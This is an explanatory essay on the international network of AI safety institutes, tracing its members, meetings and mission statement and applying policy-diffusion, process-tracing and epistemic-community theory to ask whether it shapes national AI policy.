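# How the international network of AI safety institutes influences national AI policy

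## The national institutes and the network they formed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of technical bodies from nine countries and the European Union that work together on methods for testing advanced AI systems. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. It has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no power to bind its members. But because its members work inside governments or on their behalf, their shared findings could influence national policy.

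An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Some members of the network have dropped that name or never used it. The British and American institutes were renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) after their governments' priorities for them changed. Researchers still call them all AI safety institutes because they have similar purposes and histories.

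### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that evaluations were central to the work of all three. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. A model is the trained program, and a system is the model together with the tools, filters and interface around it. In its early evaluations, the UK institute tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could also be used for harm, or act on their own in ways people would find hard to control. It also tested whether users could persuade models to ignore their safeguards.

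Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare results across models. Others test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, for instance by searching the web, writing a program and then running it.

Test results depend heavily on how testers set up the model. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do, not only what it does by default. A model that fails a task under a careless prompt may pass it under a better one, and an institute looking for dangerous abilities wants to know that it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the Network's members agreed the purpose of a test should determine whether testers measure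 best-case performance or performance under expected everyday use.

Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the public can use it. Most institutes cannot demand this access and have to negotiate for it with developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

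Araujo and colleagues identify three functions around the testing: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical. The UK institute wrote and publicly released Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. It has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting.

Contributing to standards means writing guidance on how others should test or manage AI systems. In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, with advice on setting risk thresholds and protecting models from theft. Japan's institute examines evaluation methods and helps create standards, but announced that it would not do its own research and development.

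The institutes cooperate with companies, academics and foreign governments. All of their work also involves advising their own governments, since ministries rarely employ people who can run AI safety tests.

The institutes are not regulators, which can demand information from a company, order it to change a product and penalise it for refusing. An institute can report what it found, but others must decide what to do. Araujo and colleagues list the absence of regulatory powers among the defining traits of the British, American and Japanese bodies, and suggest that it has spared them some bureaucracy and political conflict. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), Myuhng-Joo Kim, who directs the Korean institute, described it as a "sherpa" and not a regulator.

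The European AI Office is the exception. It enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and also has an AI safety unit that does work similar to an institute's. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) describes the Office as an outlier for this reason. According to the paper, the European Commission designed the Office to carry out the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties later.

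### The ten members

The model for the national institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced AI models. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

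Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, which dated from 2022. Canada founded its institute in November 2024 and France on 31 January 2025, while the Australian government announced one on 25 November 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Australia had by then belonged to the Network for a year, because membership was open to other offices with a government mandate as well as to safety institutes.

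| Member | Current body | Parent ministry or agency | Founded | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | 2025 (announcement) | None announced |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | None |
| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | 2024 | Yes: enforces the AI Act |
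| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry | 2025 | None |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | 2024 | None |
| Kenya | No institute named in the Network's announcements | – | – | – |
| Republic of Korea | Korea Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | None |
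| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre; institute since 2024 | None |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (as of April 2026) | 2023 | None |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | 2023 (announcement) | None |

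### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The institutes grew out of a series of international summits. The UK government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments said that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK and the US both announced their institutes in November 2023.

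The plan for a network dates from the next summit, in Seoul, where governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, treats the statement as the Network's founding document.

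The network's members differ slightly from the countries that signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed, and at that point both were potential members. In September 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a member list that included Kenya but not Germany or Italy.

The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, at a two-day meeting co-hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. ANSI's *US launches international AI safety network with global partners* (2024) gives the dates as 20 and 21 November, while CSIS gives them as 21 and 22 November. The American institute became the first chair. Developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network also took part in the meeting.

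The agenda had three subjects: synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), the testing of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), and risk assessment. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, set them out in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024).

The members issued a joint research agenda on synthetic content, and governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to work on it. The United States put in $3.8 million through its development agency, and Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. The money was for research projects and stayed under the funders' control. The members also released findings from a first joint test, an evaluation that several of them planned, ran and analysed together. They agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive,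 multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

### The mission statement

The text that defines the Network's purpose is about a page long and bears the date 21 November 2024. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members describe themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce them. They describe the Network as a forum for technical expertise. What they want from it is a common technical understanding of risks and remedies, which would support "interoperable principles and best practices", in other words national approaches that can work together without being identical. They set four priorities:

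- Research. Together with the scientific community, members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems and to share the most relevant results.
- Testing. Members plan to work towards common best practices for testing advanced systems. This may include joint tests and the sharing of results from tests that members run at home.
- Guidance. Members plan to facilitate shared approaches, for example to interpreting the results of tests.
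- Inclusion. Members plan to engage countries, partners and other interested groups in all regions and at all levels of development, by sharing information and technical tools in an accessible way, so that more of them can take part in the science and practice of AI safety.

The wording is cautious. The members "plan" to pursue each priority "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole list applies "in line with our mandates". They do not commit to adopting any rule, testing any particular model or passing their findings to their governments, and they do not mention regulation. The fourth priority is broader than NIST's summary at the launch, "advancing global inclusion and information sharing", because the members also hope to help others become able to do the work themselves.

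### Meetings since the launch

In San Francisco, the members planned to prepare a roadmap for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and NIST announced that broader joint tests would lead up to the summit. The UK and Australian governments' later accounts of the Network do not describe a separate meeting in Paris.

Starting with a directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, the Network attached several of its meetings to scientific conferences. The Vancouver meeting took place alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic event in the field. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine members as attending, all except Kenya. Two publications accompanied the meeting: a research agenda on managing risks from AI-generated content, led by Australia and Canada, and the results of a third joint test, from Singapore and the United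 Kingdom.

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The network's new name and the UK's position as Network Coordinator both date from this meeting. The British government announced the UK's position on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The coordinator helps to shape the members' common work on measurement but has no authority over them. The government named the same ten members as at the launch.

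On 13 February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on after San Diego and questions they had left open. They planned to meet again at the AI Impact Summit in India to compare lessons and settle priorities for their next phase. The summit's participants state that they gathered in New Delhi on 19 February, in a declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). It is less clear whether the Network held its own session there, and the UK institute does not mention one in its later account of the year.

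The most recent full meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, again alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and industry leaders and civil society organisations attended. The Network published its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the same time. Members also published papers on some of the questions from February. The Singaporean institute wrote about how to test whole AI systems, the Canadian one about what testers should disclose, and the French one about what to test first when time and money are short. The next documents will focus particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

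Members have also been signing bilateral agreements. The British and Australian institutes signed one in May 2026, and the Canadian and Korean institutes signed another in July. On 13 October the British and Canadian governments renewed theirs, which covers information on the risks of the most advanced models, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). These agreements exist alongside the Network and do not change its membership.

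As of mid-October 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced a new member or a replacement for the UK as coordinator. Germany may be the most likely country to join next. It signed the Seoul Statement but was not listed as a founding member. Its government formally decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI safety and security institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), but the July list of members did not include Germany.

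## What it means to influence a national policy

The Network has influenced a national policy if the government would have decided differently had the Network not existed. Nobody can observe what the government would have decided in that case, so any claim of influence is an inference from incomplete evidence. For example, the German government decided to found an institute about a year and a half after the Network began, but this order of events does not show that the Network influenced the decision.

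Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, notes that a researcher studying a single event may compare what happened with plausible alternatives that did not happen. To assess the Network's influence, the researcher would imagine that the Network did not exist but that the national institutes and their bilateral agreements did. Araujo and colleagues described these agreements as numerous in October 2024. Suppose a Canadian official learns a testing method from a British colleague at a Network meeting. The Network made a difference only if the official would not have learned the method through the two countries' partnership, which dates from May 2024.

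Influence does not always produce a visible change. A government may keep a rule it would otherwise have dropped, or pass a law two years sooner. It may even abandon a planned law because the Network's voluntary guidance seems sufficient, an influence that people who want stricter rules might not welcome.

### Influence and convergence

Convergence is easier to measure than influence. In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) define convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time. They use the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average. If the standard deviation of national policies falls between two dates, the policies have converged.

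Suppose three governments require developers to report a new model 0, 30 and 90 days before release, respectively, and five years later all three require 30 days. The average notice period has fallen from 40 days to 30, and the standard deviation has fallen to zero. We can tell from this that the rules became identical and somewhat weaker on average, but not why they changed.

Influence can also occur without convergence, which Braun and Gilardi (2006) stress is only one possible outcome when policies spread. A government may study a foreign policy closely and decide to avoid it. Holzinger and Knill also point out that a subgroup of countries can converge on a position far from the rest, so the Network's ten members could become more alike while moving away from other countries.

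### How policies spread

Researchers use the term diffusion when the choices of some countries and international actors affect what others do later (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006, *Introduction*). *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007), a review of the field, identifies four theories of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and social construction. In social construction, experts and international organisations shape what governments come to see as a proper policy. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* uses nearly the same list, but with emulation, or imitation, in place of social construction.

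Holzinger and Knill's list suits the Network better because it also covers policies that became similar without diffusion. They distinguish five mechanisms by what triggers them and how governments respond. The last column applies their list to the Network.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | What the government does | Could the Network be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Political demand or pressure | Submits | No: it has no sanctions or loans to use |
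| International harmonisation | A legal obligation under international law | Complies | No: it has no treaty |
| Regulatory competition | Competitive pressure | Adjusts its rules to those of its rivals | Unlikely: the pressure comes from markets |
| Transnational communication | Information about policies elsewhere | Learns, imitates, or adopts a shared or recommended model | Yes |
| Independent problem-solving | The same problem arising in several countries | Arrives at a similar answer alone | No |

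Imposition, or coercion, requires unequal power. Holzinger and Knill's typical case is a lender, such as the International Monetary Fund, that makes a loan conditional on a change in economic policy. An example in AI policy would be a large country threatening tariffs unless a smaller one drops its AI law.

Regulatory competition can change a government's policy without anyone threatening it directly. For example, a government might weaken a testing requirement because it expects developers to invest elsewhere if it doesn't. But Holzinger and Knill expect competition to lead countries to converge at a high level of regulation if those with strict product standards can keep non-compliant products out of their markets.

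Independent problem-solving is the easiest mechanism to mistake for influence. Holzinger and Knill compare it to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment when it rains. If a new model turned out to be good at cyberattacks, ten governments might order tests of it within a month without consulting one another. Strictly, the mechanism requires governments not to know about each other's choices, which is rare among countries whose AI officials meet several times a year. In realistic cases, governments respond to a shared problem but also communicate with each other to some extent.

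The remaining mechanism is communication, which can lead governments to learn from one another or to imitate one another. A government that learns considers whether a foreign policy would work at home, and may conclude that it would not, while one that imitates wants to conform. Imitation also takes fewer resources than analysis. According to the research that Holzinger and Knill review, governments imitate more readily when many others have already adopted a policy, when they feel pressed for time, and when nobody understands the consequences well.

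Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons later drew together a set of studies and found strong support for competition and imitation. They doubted that governments learn as rationally as economics textbooks describe, because that would take too much information. Their cases include taxation, investor protection and privatisation, so the finding may not carry over to AI. But conditions in AI policy do seem to favour imitation, because officials feel hurried and have little evidence on which policies work.

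The Network could encourage either kind of response, but Holzinger and Knill describe two further routes that fit it more closely. In transnational problem-solving, experts from several countries develop an answer together and then take it back to their own countries. This is how epistemic communities, the expert networks in Peter Haas's theory, are supposed to work. In policy promotion, an international body recommends a model, and governments that deviate from it have to justify doing so. The body may publish best practices, review its members' policies or rank them. The Network publishes best practices for testing, but its mission statement does not provide for reviews or rankings of national policies, so any pressure it puts on governments this way is probably mild.

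Governments often use international bodies to spread their own policies, which complicates the question of influence. Holzinger and Knill explain that a country whose approach becomes the international one does not have to adjust to another country's. If British testing methods spread through the Network, the Network's own contribution is whatever Britain could not have achieved through direct contact. That contribution may still be large. Holzinger and Knill cite research by Kristine Kern which found that policy models spread faster and more widely among members of the same international institution than through bilateral contact.

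### Which decisions the Network might change

"National policy" covers decisions that differ in who makes them and how hard they are to change. At least five kinds are relevant to the Network:

- Creating a body. Ministers may only need to reorganise an office they already have, as in Singapore.
- Taking a negotiating position. Officials settle what to ask for at a summit or in treaty talks, usually in private, so influence on these choices leaves little public evidence.
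- Issuing technical guidance. An institute's own staff can often write this, like the American institute's 2024 draft on the misuse of powerful models.
- Passing a statute. A ministry has to draft it and a legislature has to vote for it, while companies and other ministries have time to object.
- Making a single decision. A minister might, for example, keep a model out of government offices after a worrying test. The next minister could decide otherwise.

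A Network document can change guidance without changing any law. The people who attend the Network's meetings often write their institute's guidance or work alongside those who do, so they can quickly adopt a better testing method if they find it convincing. They cannot pass laws, and a legislature also has to consider costs, industry's objections and the powers of existing regulators, which may have little to do with the quality of a testing method. Holzinger and Knill expect communication to produce less convergence where a foreign model would require far-reaching changes to domestic institutions, and statutes are more likely than guidance to require such changes.

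How closely guidance is tied to law varies by member. Araujo and colleagues describe standards work in Japan and the United States as light-touch development of procedures, while in the European Union it contributes to a wider regulatory process. A change in European guidance may therefore have legal consequences that the same change in Japan would not have.

Even a statute may not be implemented. Holzinger and Knill study only the policies that governments adopt, and they warn that adoption is a poor predictor of implementation. For example, a law might require tests based on the Network's methods while the responsible agency has no staff able to run them.

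### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for finding out why a particular event happened. Collier defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which researchers select and analyse in light of their questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps to tell one explanation from another. For a clause in a national law, this evidence might include dated drafts, minutes, consultation responses and interviews with its drafters.

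Collier emphasises that researchers must describe a change well before they can explain it. This requires accurate snapshots of several moments during the change. For example, if the final law contains a clause on capability elicitation, a researcher would want to know whether the clause was already in the draft written before the Network published anything on the subject.

Researchers can then test each explanation in different ways. One is a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible. For example, a Network document can have shaped a clause only if it existed before the drafters settled on their wording and they knew what was in it. If either condition is not met, researchers can rule out that explanation. Meeting both does not prove influence, because drafters may know a document well and not use it.

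A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation if found but barely weaken it if missing. BetterEvaluation explains that the name refers to finding a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. For the Network, the equivalent might be a ministry memo stating that officials read the Network's text and then used it to replace their own clause. Most ministries would not publish such a memo, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the Network's influence.

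Collier also describes weaker and stronger tests. Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as an official's praise for the Network in a speech, makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others, but BetterEvaluation cautions that such evidence is rarely available.

Collier advises against applying these categories rigidly. In a 2019 addendum, he recommends work that treats the strength of evidence as a matter of degree, and work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations, which are not always mutually exclusive. For example, a government might add a clause partly because its voters demanded action and partly because the Network had a suitable text ready.

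### A worked example

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) treats the probabilities as rational degrees of belief, given the limited information we have. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a country passes a law with a clause on how to test AI models. Before looking at the text, we think there is a probability of 0.3 that the Network shaped the clause. This is the prior. We then notice that the clause resembles a Network document. If the Network did shape it, a resemblance is very likely, say 0.9. But the drafters may have drawn on the same research or the same British guidance as the Network, so a resemblance is also fairly likely without any influence, say 0.6. The updated probability is:

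(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The numerator covers the cases in which the Network shaped the clause and the texts are similar, and the denominator covers all cases in which the texts are similar. The resemblance raises the probability that the Network shaped the clause only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.39.

Now suppose that we instead find an explicit citation of the Network in the official notes to the clause. We put its probability at 0.6 if the Network shaped the clause and at 0.05 if it did not:

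(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 0.84

The citation is less likely than the resemblance where there was influence (0.6 against 0.9), yet it is far better evidence. What counts is the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 12 for the citation and only 1.5 for the resemblance. The same method also gives the probability of influence if we look for the evidence and do not find it:

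| Evidence | Probability with influence | Probability without influence | Result if found | Result if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Explicit citation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

Similarity works like a loose hoop test here, because finding it slightly raises the probability of influence, but its absence lowers it a lot. The citation is more like a smoking gun, although in this example its absence also lowers the probability considerably. The size of that drop depends on our guess that drafters influenced by the Network would cite it 60 per cent of the time. If they did so only 20 per cent of the time, a missing citation would lower the probability from 0.30 to just 0.27.

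The most doubtful number is probably the 0.05 chance that drafters would cite the Network even if it had not influenced the policy. Holzinger and Knill note that governments sometimes copy others to justify conclusions they have already reached. Drafters could cite the Network for the same reason. If the chance were 0.3, finding a citation would raise the probability of influence only to about 0.46.

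The citation and the similar wording are also not independent pieces of evidence. Drafters who cite a document are likely to borrow its wording, so the similarity adds little once we have found the citation.

### The first institutes came before the Network

The spread of the institutes is a good test of the definition. By late 2024 several governments had founded similar bodies and joined the same network, but the dates mostly rule out the Network as the cause of the similarity.

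| Member | Founding steps | Timing relative to the Network's launch in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | 19 and 12 months before |
| United States | Announcement in November 2023 | 12 months before |
| Japan | Institute in February 2024 | 9 months before |
| European Union | AI Office in early 2024 | More than 6 months before |
| Singapore | Existing centre given the role in May 2024 | 6 months before |
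| Canada | Funding in April 2024, institute in November 2024 | 7 months before, and the same month |
| Republic of Korea | Institute in 2024 | Late in the same year |
| France | Institute in January 2025 | 2 months after |
| Australia | Announcement in November 2025 | 12 months after |

A cause has to come before its effect. The Network fails this hoop test as an explanation for the creation of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which Araujo and colleagues call the first wave, and of the European AI Office. All four bodies existed or had been announced by the Seoul summit of May 2024, and Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, which gives an earlier launch date for the Network than other accounts, places the launch at that summit.

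Governments might have acted in anticipation of a network, for instance to secure a seat in it. This would count as influence under the definition, because they would have decided differently without the prospect of the Network. Such anticipation is implausible for the first wave of institutes. As late as July 2024, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reported on an expert workshop that still discussed international coordination through a network as a possibility. Anticipation is more plausible for Singapore, which designated its institute in the same month as the Seoul summit, and for Korea, which Araujo and colleagues did not yet list in October 2024. Canada had announced C$50 million for its institute before the summit.

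Imitation of the British model fits the dates much better. The UK taskforce was seven months old when the United States announced its institute and ten months old when Japan founded one. Araujo and colleagues think the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced all three bodies. They did not set out to explain why the institutes emerged, so this is an informed judgement and not the result of process tracing.

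The main alternative to imitation is that the governments were all responding to rapid progress in AI. This could explain why several of them wanted more expertise at once, but not why they chose such similar bodies when they could have given the job to a regulator, a university or a defence laboratory. The American and Japanese bodies shared the British one's name, its focus on evaluations and its lack of regulatory powers. Such specific similarities are better evidence of imitation than a general interest in safety would be, but they do not show how much the American and Japanese officials learned from the British experience and how much they simply copied.

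The European Union is different because it began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, two years before Britain set up its taskforce. The EU therefore cannot have copied that original design from Britain, though Britain's example may help explain why the EU's AI Office later took on the work of an AI safety institute.

The similarity of the early institutes therefore helped make a network possible, so it cannot count as one of the Network's effects. It also makes later similarities harder to interpret, because bodies with the same purpose and the same British model might well have produced similar guidance without meeting as a group.

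Australia is a better candidate for influence, because it joined the Network before it had an institute and its officials had regular contact with countries that already had one. But Australia could also have copied the British institute without joining the Network. We would need evidence from inside the Australian government to tell which explanation is right, such as advice to ministers that cited the country's role in the Network as a reason to found the institute.

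## Whether the institutes' officials form an epistemic community

If the Network influenced Australia or any other government, it probably did so through the officials who attend its meetings. These officials cannot pressure a government, so their influence would have to come from what they know and how much ministers trust them. The best-known theory of how experts gain this kind of influence is the theory of epistemic communities, which Peter Haas put in its standard form in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992).

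### What Haas means by the term

Haas doubts that states know their interests on technical problems, although many theories of international relations assume that they do. A minister who does not know whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen can hardly know whether the country would gain from requiring tests. Someone has to explain the problem first, which gives that person some power.

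An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

- Values. Members hold principled beliefs that give them a reason to act.
- Causal beliefs. They have a common account of what produces the problems in their field, and from it they work out which policies would lead to which results.
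- Tests of validity. They use the same criteria, which they set themselves, to decide what counts as knowledge.
- A policy aim. They direct their professional skills at a common set of problems, presumably because they believe that people will be better off as a result.

They do not have to be natural scientists or meet formally, and they may all live in one country.

Other groups share some of these things but not all of them. Haas separates the groups by whether their members have values and causal beliefs in common:

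| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared values | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of agencies |

For example, economists as a whole are a profession, while the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Haas expects the members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. He sees government agencies as working largely to preserve their missions and budgets. The AI safety institutes are government bodies, so under this scheme they belong in the bottom right-hand corner of the table unless evidence shows they belong elsewhere.

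Haas wants to explain experts' influence. He writes that epistemic communities provide consensual knowledge but do not necessarily generate truth. The institutes' officials could therefore meet all four of his criteria and still mislead their governments.

### From uncertainty to lasting influence

Haas's explanation has three stages, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

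Governments are uncertain when the success of their policy depends on what other states do, or when they can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. Raw data are then of limited use. They need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened in it. Politicians do not always notice how little they understand, so they often seek this advice only after a crisis.

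The experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes and effects and pointing out links to other problems, and they help to formulate policies. They may tell a government directly what its interest is, or draw attention to one aspect of the problem and let ministers work out the rest. Ministers still make the decision, but they have fewer options to choose from because the experts have explained that some would fail.

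The experts' influence lasts if they gain posts in ministries and international secretariats. Their view of the problem then becomes part of how these offices work, and can remain so after the crisis that brought the experts in. A government that has adopted the view may also pass it on to other governments.

Suppose an institute finds that a chatbot's safeguards work in English but fail in its country's main language. Ministers who were content to leave testing to the developer's home country may now decide they have a stake in it too. If the institute's staff then write the government's testing guidance, the next minister will inherit both the guidance and their view of the problem.

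Haas also accepts that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He thinks experts brought in for these reasons can still move a policy towards goals the politicians did not have in mind.

### What the case studies found

One of Haas's early cases, from 1989, was pollution in the Mediterranean, where ecologists formed the epistemic community. Several other groups of natural scientists shared some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not all their values, and became their allies. A small epistemic community can therefore work through a much larger group of experts who only partly agree with it.

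Ozone depletion resembled advanced AI in that governments had to decide how to respond to a threat that was still hypothetical. Haas credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists with framing the issue before the later negotiations and with identifying specific policies. Some of these scientists worked for companies and kept to their conclusions even though these went against their employers' immediate economic needs.

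Nuclear arms control is the case most like AI safety. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in it. This community was a collection of factions with enough common ground to oppose their intellectual and political rivals. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) adds, drawing on Adler's account, that the US government had initially selected the experts and that they had no way of testing their theory, because the nuclear wars in it were imaginary. Policymakers treated the theory as proven anyway, and it helped to produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

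Adler's case suggests that experts can influence governments, but it is weaker evidence for the Network's influence. The American experts formed a national community, and their ideas reached other countries without an international network of institutes. The British institute might likewise have spread its ideas about testing through the British government alone.

Haas cites central bankers to help show how epistemic communities differ from other groups of experts. In the early 1980s, when many countries could not repay their debts, these bankers all feared that panic withdrawals from a single large bank could end in a worldwide financial catastrophe. But they did not initially agree on how to strengthen the payments system, according to Kapstein (1992) in *Between power and purpose*. They had expertise, high office and a shared view of the danger, but they lacked a common policy aim.

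The main banking countries later adopted common rules on how much capital a bank must hold, but state power may explain this better than expert consensus. The United States and Britain agreed on a standard in 1987, and a wider group of countries accepted a common one in 1988. Countries whose banks wanted to do business in New York and London had good reason to accept it, whatever their own experts thought.

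*Knowledge, power and monetary bargaining*, an article on European monetary union, treats central bankers as an epistemic community but explains the content of the Maastricht Treaty largely by underlying structural factors. Even when experts agree and persuade governments, the result may be less cooperation. In another case that Haas reviews, negotiations over international commodity agreements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policies collapsed.

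We cannot tell from these cases how often experts succeed. Cross complains that researchers have mostly studied single cases and rarely compared them. Researchers also have a reason to pick cases where experts seem to have mattered, so the published record probably makes epistemic communities look more powerful than they are.

### Whether government officials can be members

Haas did not exclude officials from epistemic communities, although many of his readers have assumed that such a community consists of scientists outside government, which would rule out the institutes' staff. Cross argues explicitly for including officials. She points out that governments often bring experts together themselves, as the United States did in arms control, and that experts inside government may have better access to decision-makers. She quotes two earlier researchers, William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis,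 who thought that what members say matters more than where they work.

Her best example is the European Union Military Committee, whose members are three-star generals and admirals representing their countries. They told her they reach consensus easily because they have similar training and careers. When senior EU military officials receive firm instructions from their capital that conflict with an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out. These officials have become loyal to one another, which their governments did not ask for.

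Cross would distinguish an epistemic community from an ordinary committee by interviewing the group's members and the people who deal with them. She would ask whether the group produces more than its formal role requires, and whether its members knew each other from earlier jobs, meet informally outside work, and have their own professional norms. She treats cohesion as a matter of degree and proposes four measures of it: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture.

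The Network's cohesion is probably moderate at best by these measures. Its members hold a full meeting only every six months or so, while the generals on the EU committee are permanent representatives who see each other all the time. Joint tests give the institutes' technical staff some contact beyond these meetings, and some staff share a background because they used to work for the same few developers. It would take interviews to find out whether they have anything like the generals' loyalty to one another.

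Experts in a governmental body can apparently influence international guidelines. Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, examined how the United Nations came to deal with space debris, the dead satellites and fragments that orbit the Earth. Experts from non-governmental organisations helped put the problem on the agenda of the UN's committee on outer space. Experts from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a body of national space agencies, then influenced the guidelines that the UN committee adopted on preventing new debris. This body resembles the Network more closely than any of the classic cases, because technical agencies worked out the substance of the guidelines and states then adopted it.

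However, Machoň's test of influence is rather easy to pass, because he counts a political decision that fits the experts' interest as a sign that they influenced it. As the example of the similar clause showed, a decision may match what experts wanted for reasons unrelated to them.

### The four criteria applied to the Network

The Network's members share some values, since all of them think that governments and the public should understand what advanced AI systems can do, but their reasons may differ. In their 2024 mission statement, they wanted to advance AI safety. In the February 2026 summary of their discussions, which the UK AI Security Institute published, they want shared methods to build trust and "support confident adoption". A person can hold both aims, but they conflict when a popular product gets a bad test result. The new names of the British and American institutes suggest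 that their governments' priorities also differ. The shared values therefore seem limited, and most people who work in AI would accept them.

Causal beliefs would have to include a view of how AI systems come to cause harm. According to the February summary, the members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how the characteristic under test could lead to real-world harm. A risk model is almost exactly what Haas means by a causal belief. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the participants' stated reason was that some evaluations, such as those on public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. Two officials could agree on how a model might help a hacker and still disagree on whether every test needs a risk model.

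The members do share causal beliefs about testing. For instance, they agree that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. But these beliefs only help a government detect problems. To recommend a policy, the officials would also need to agree on how serious a problem is and which measures would reduce it.

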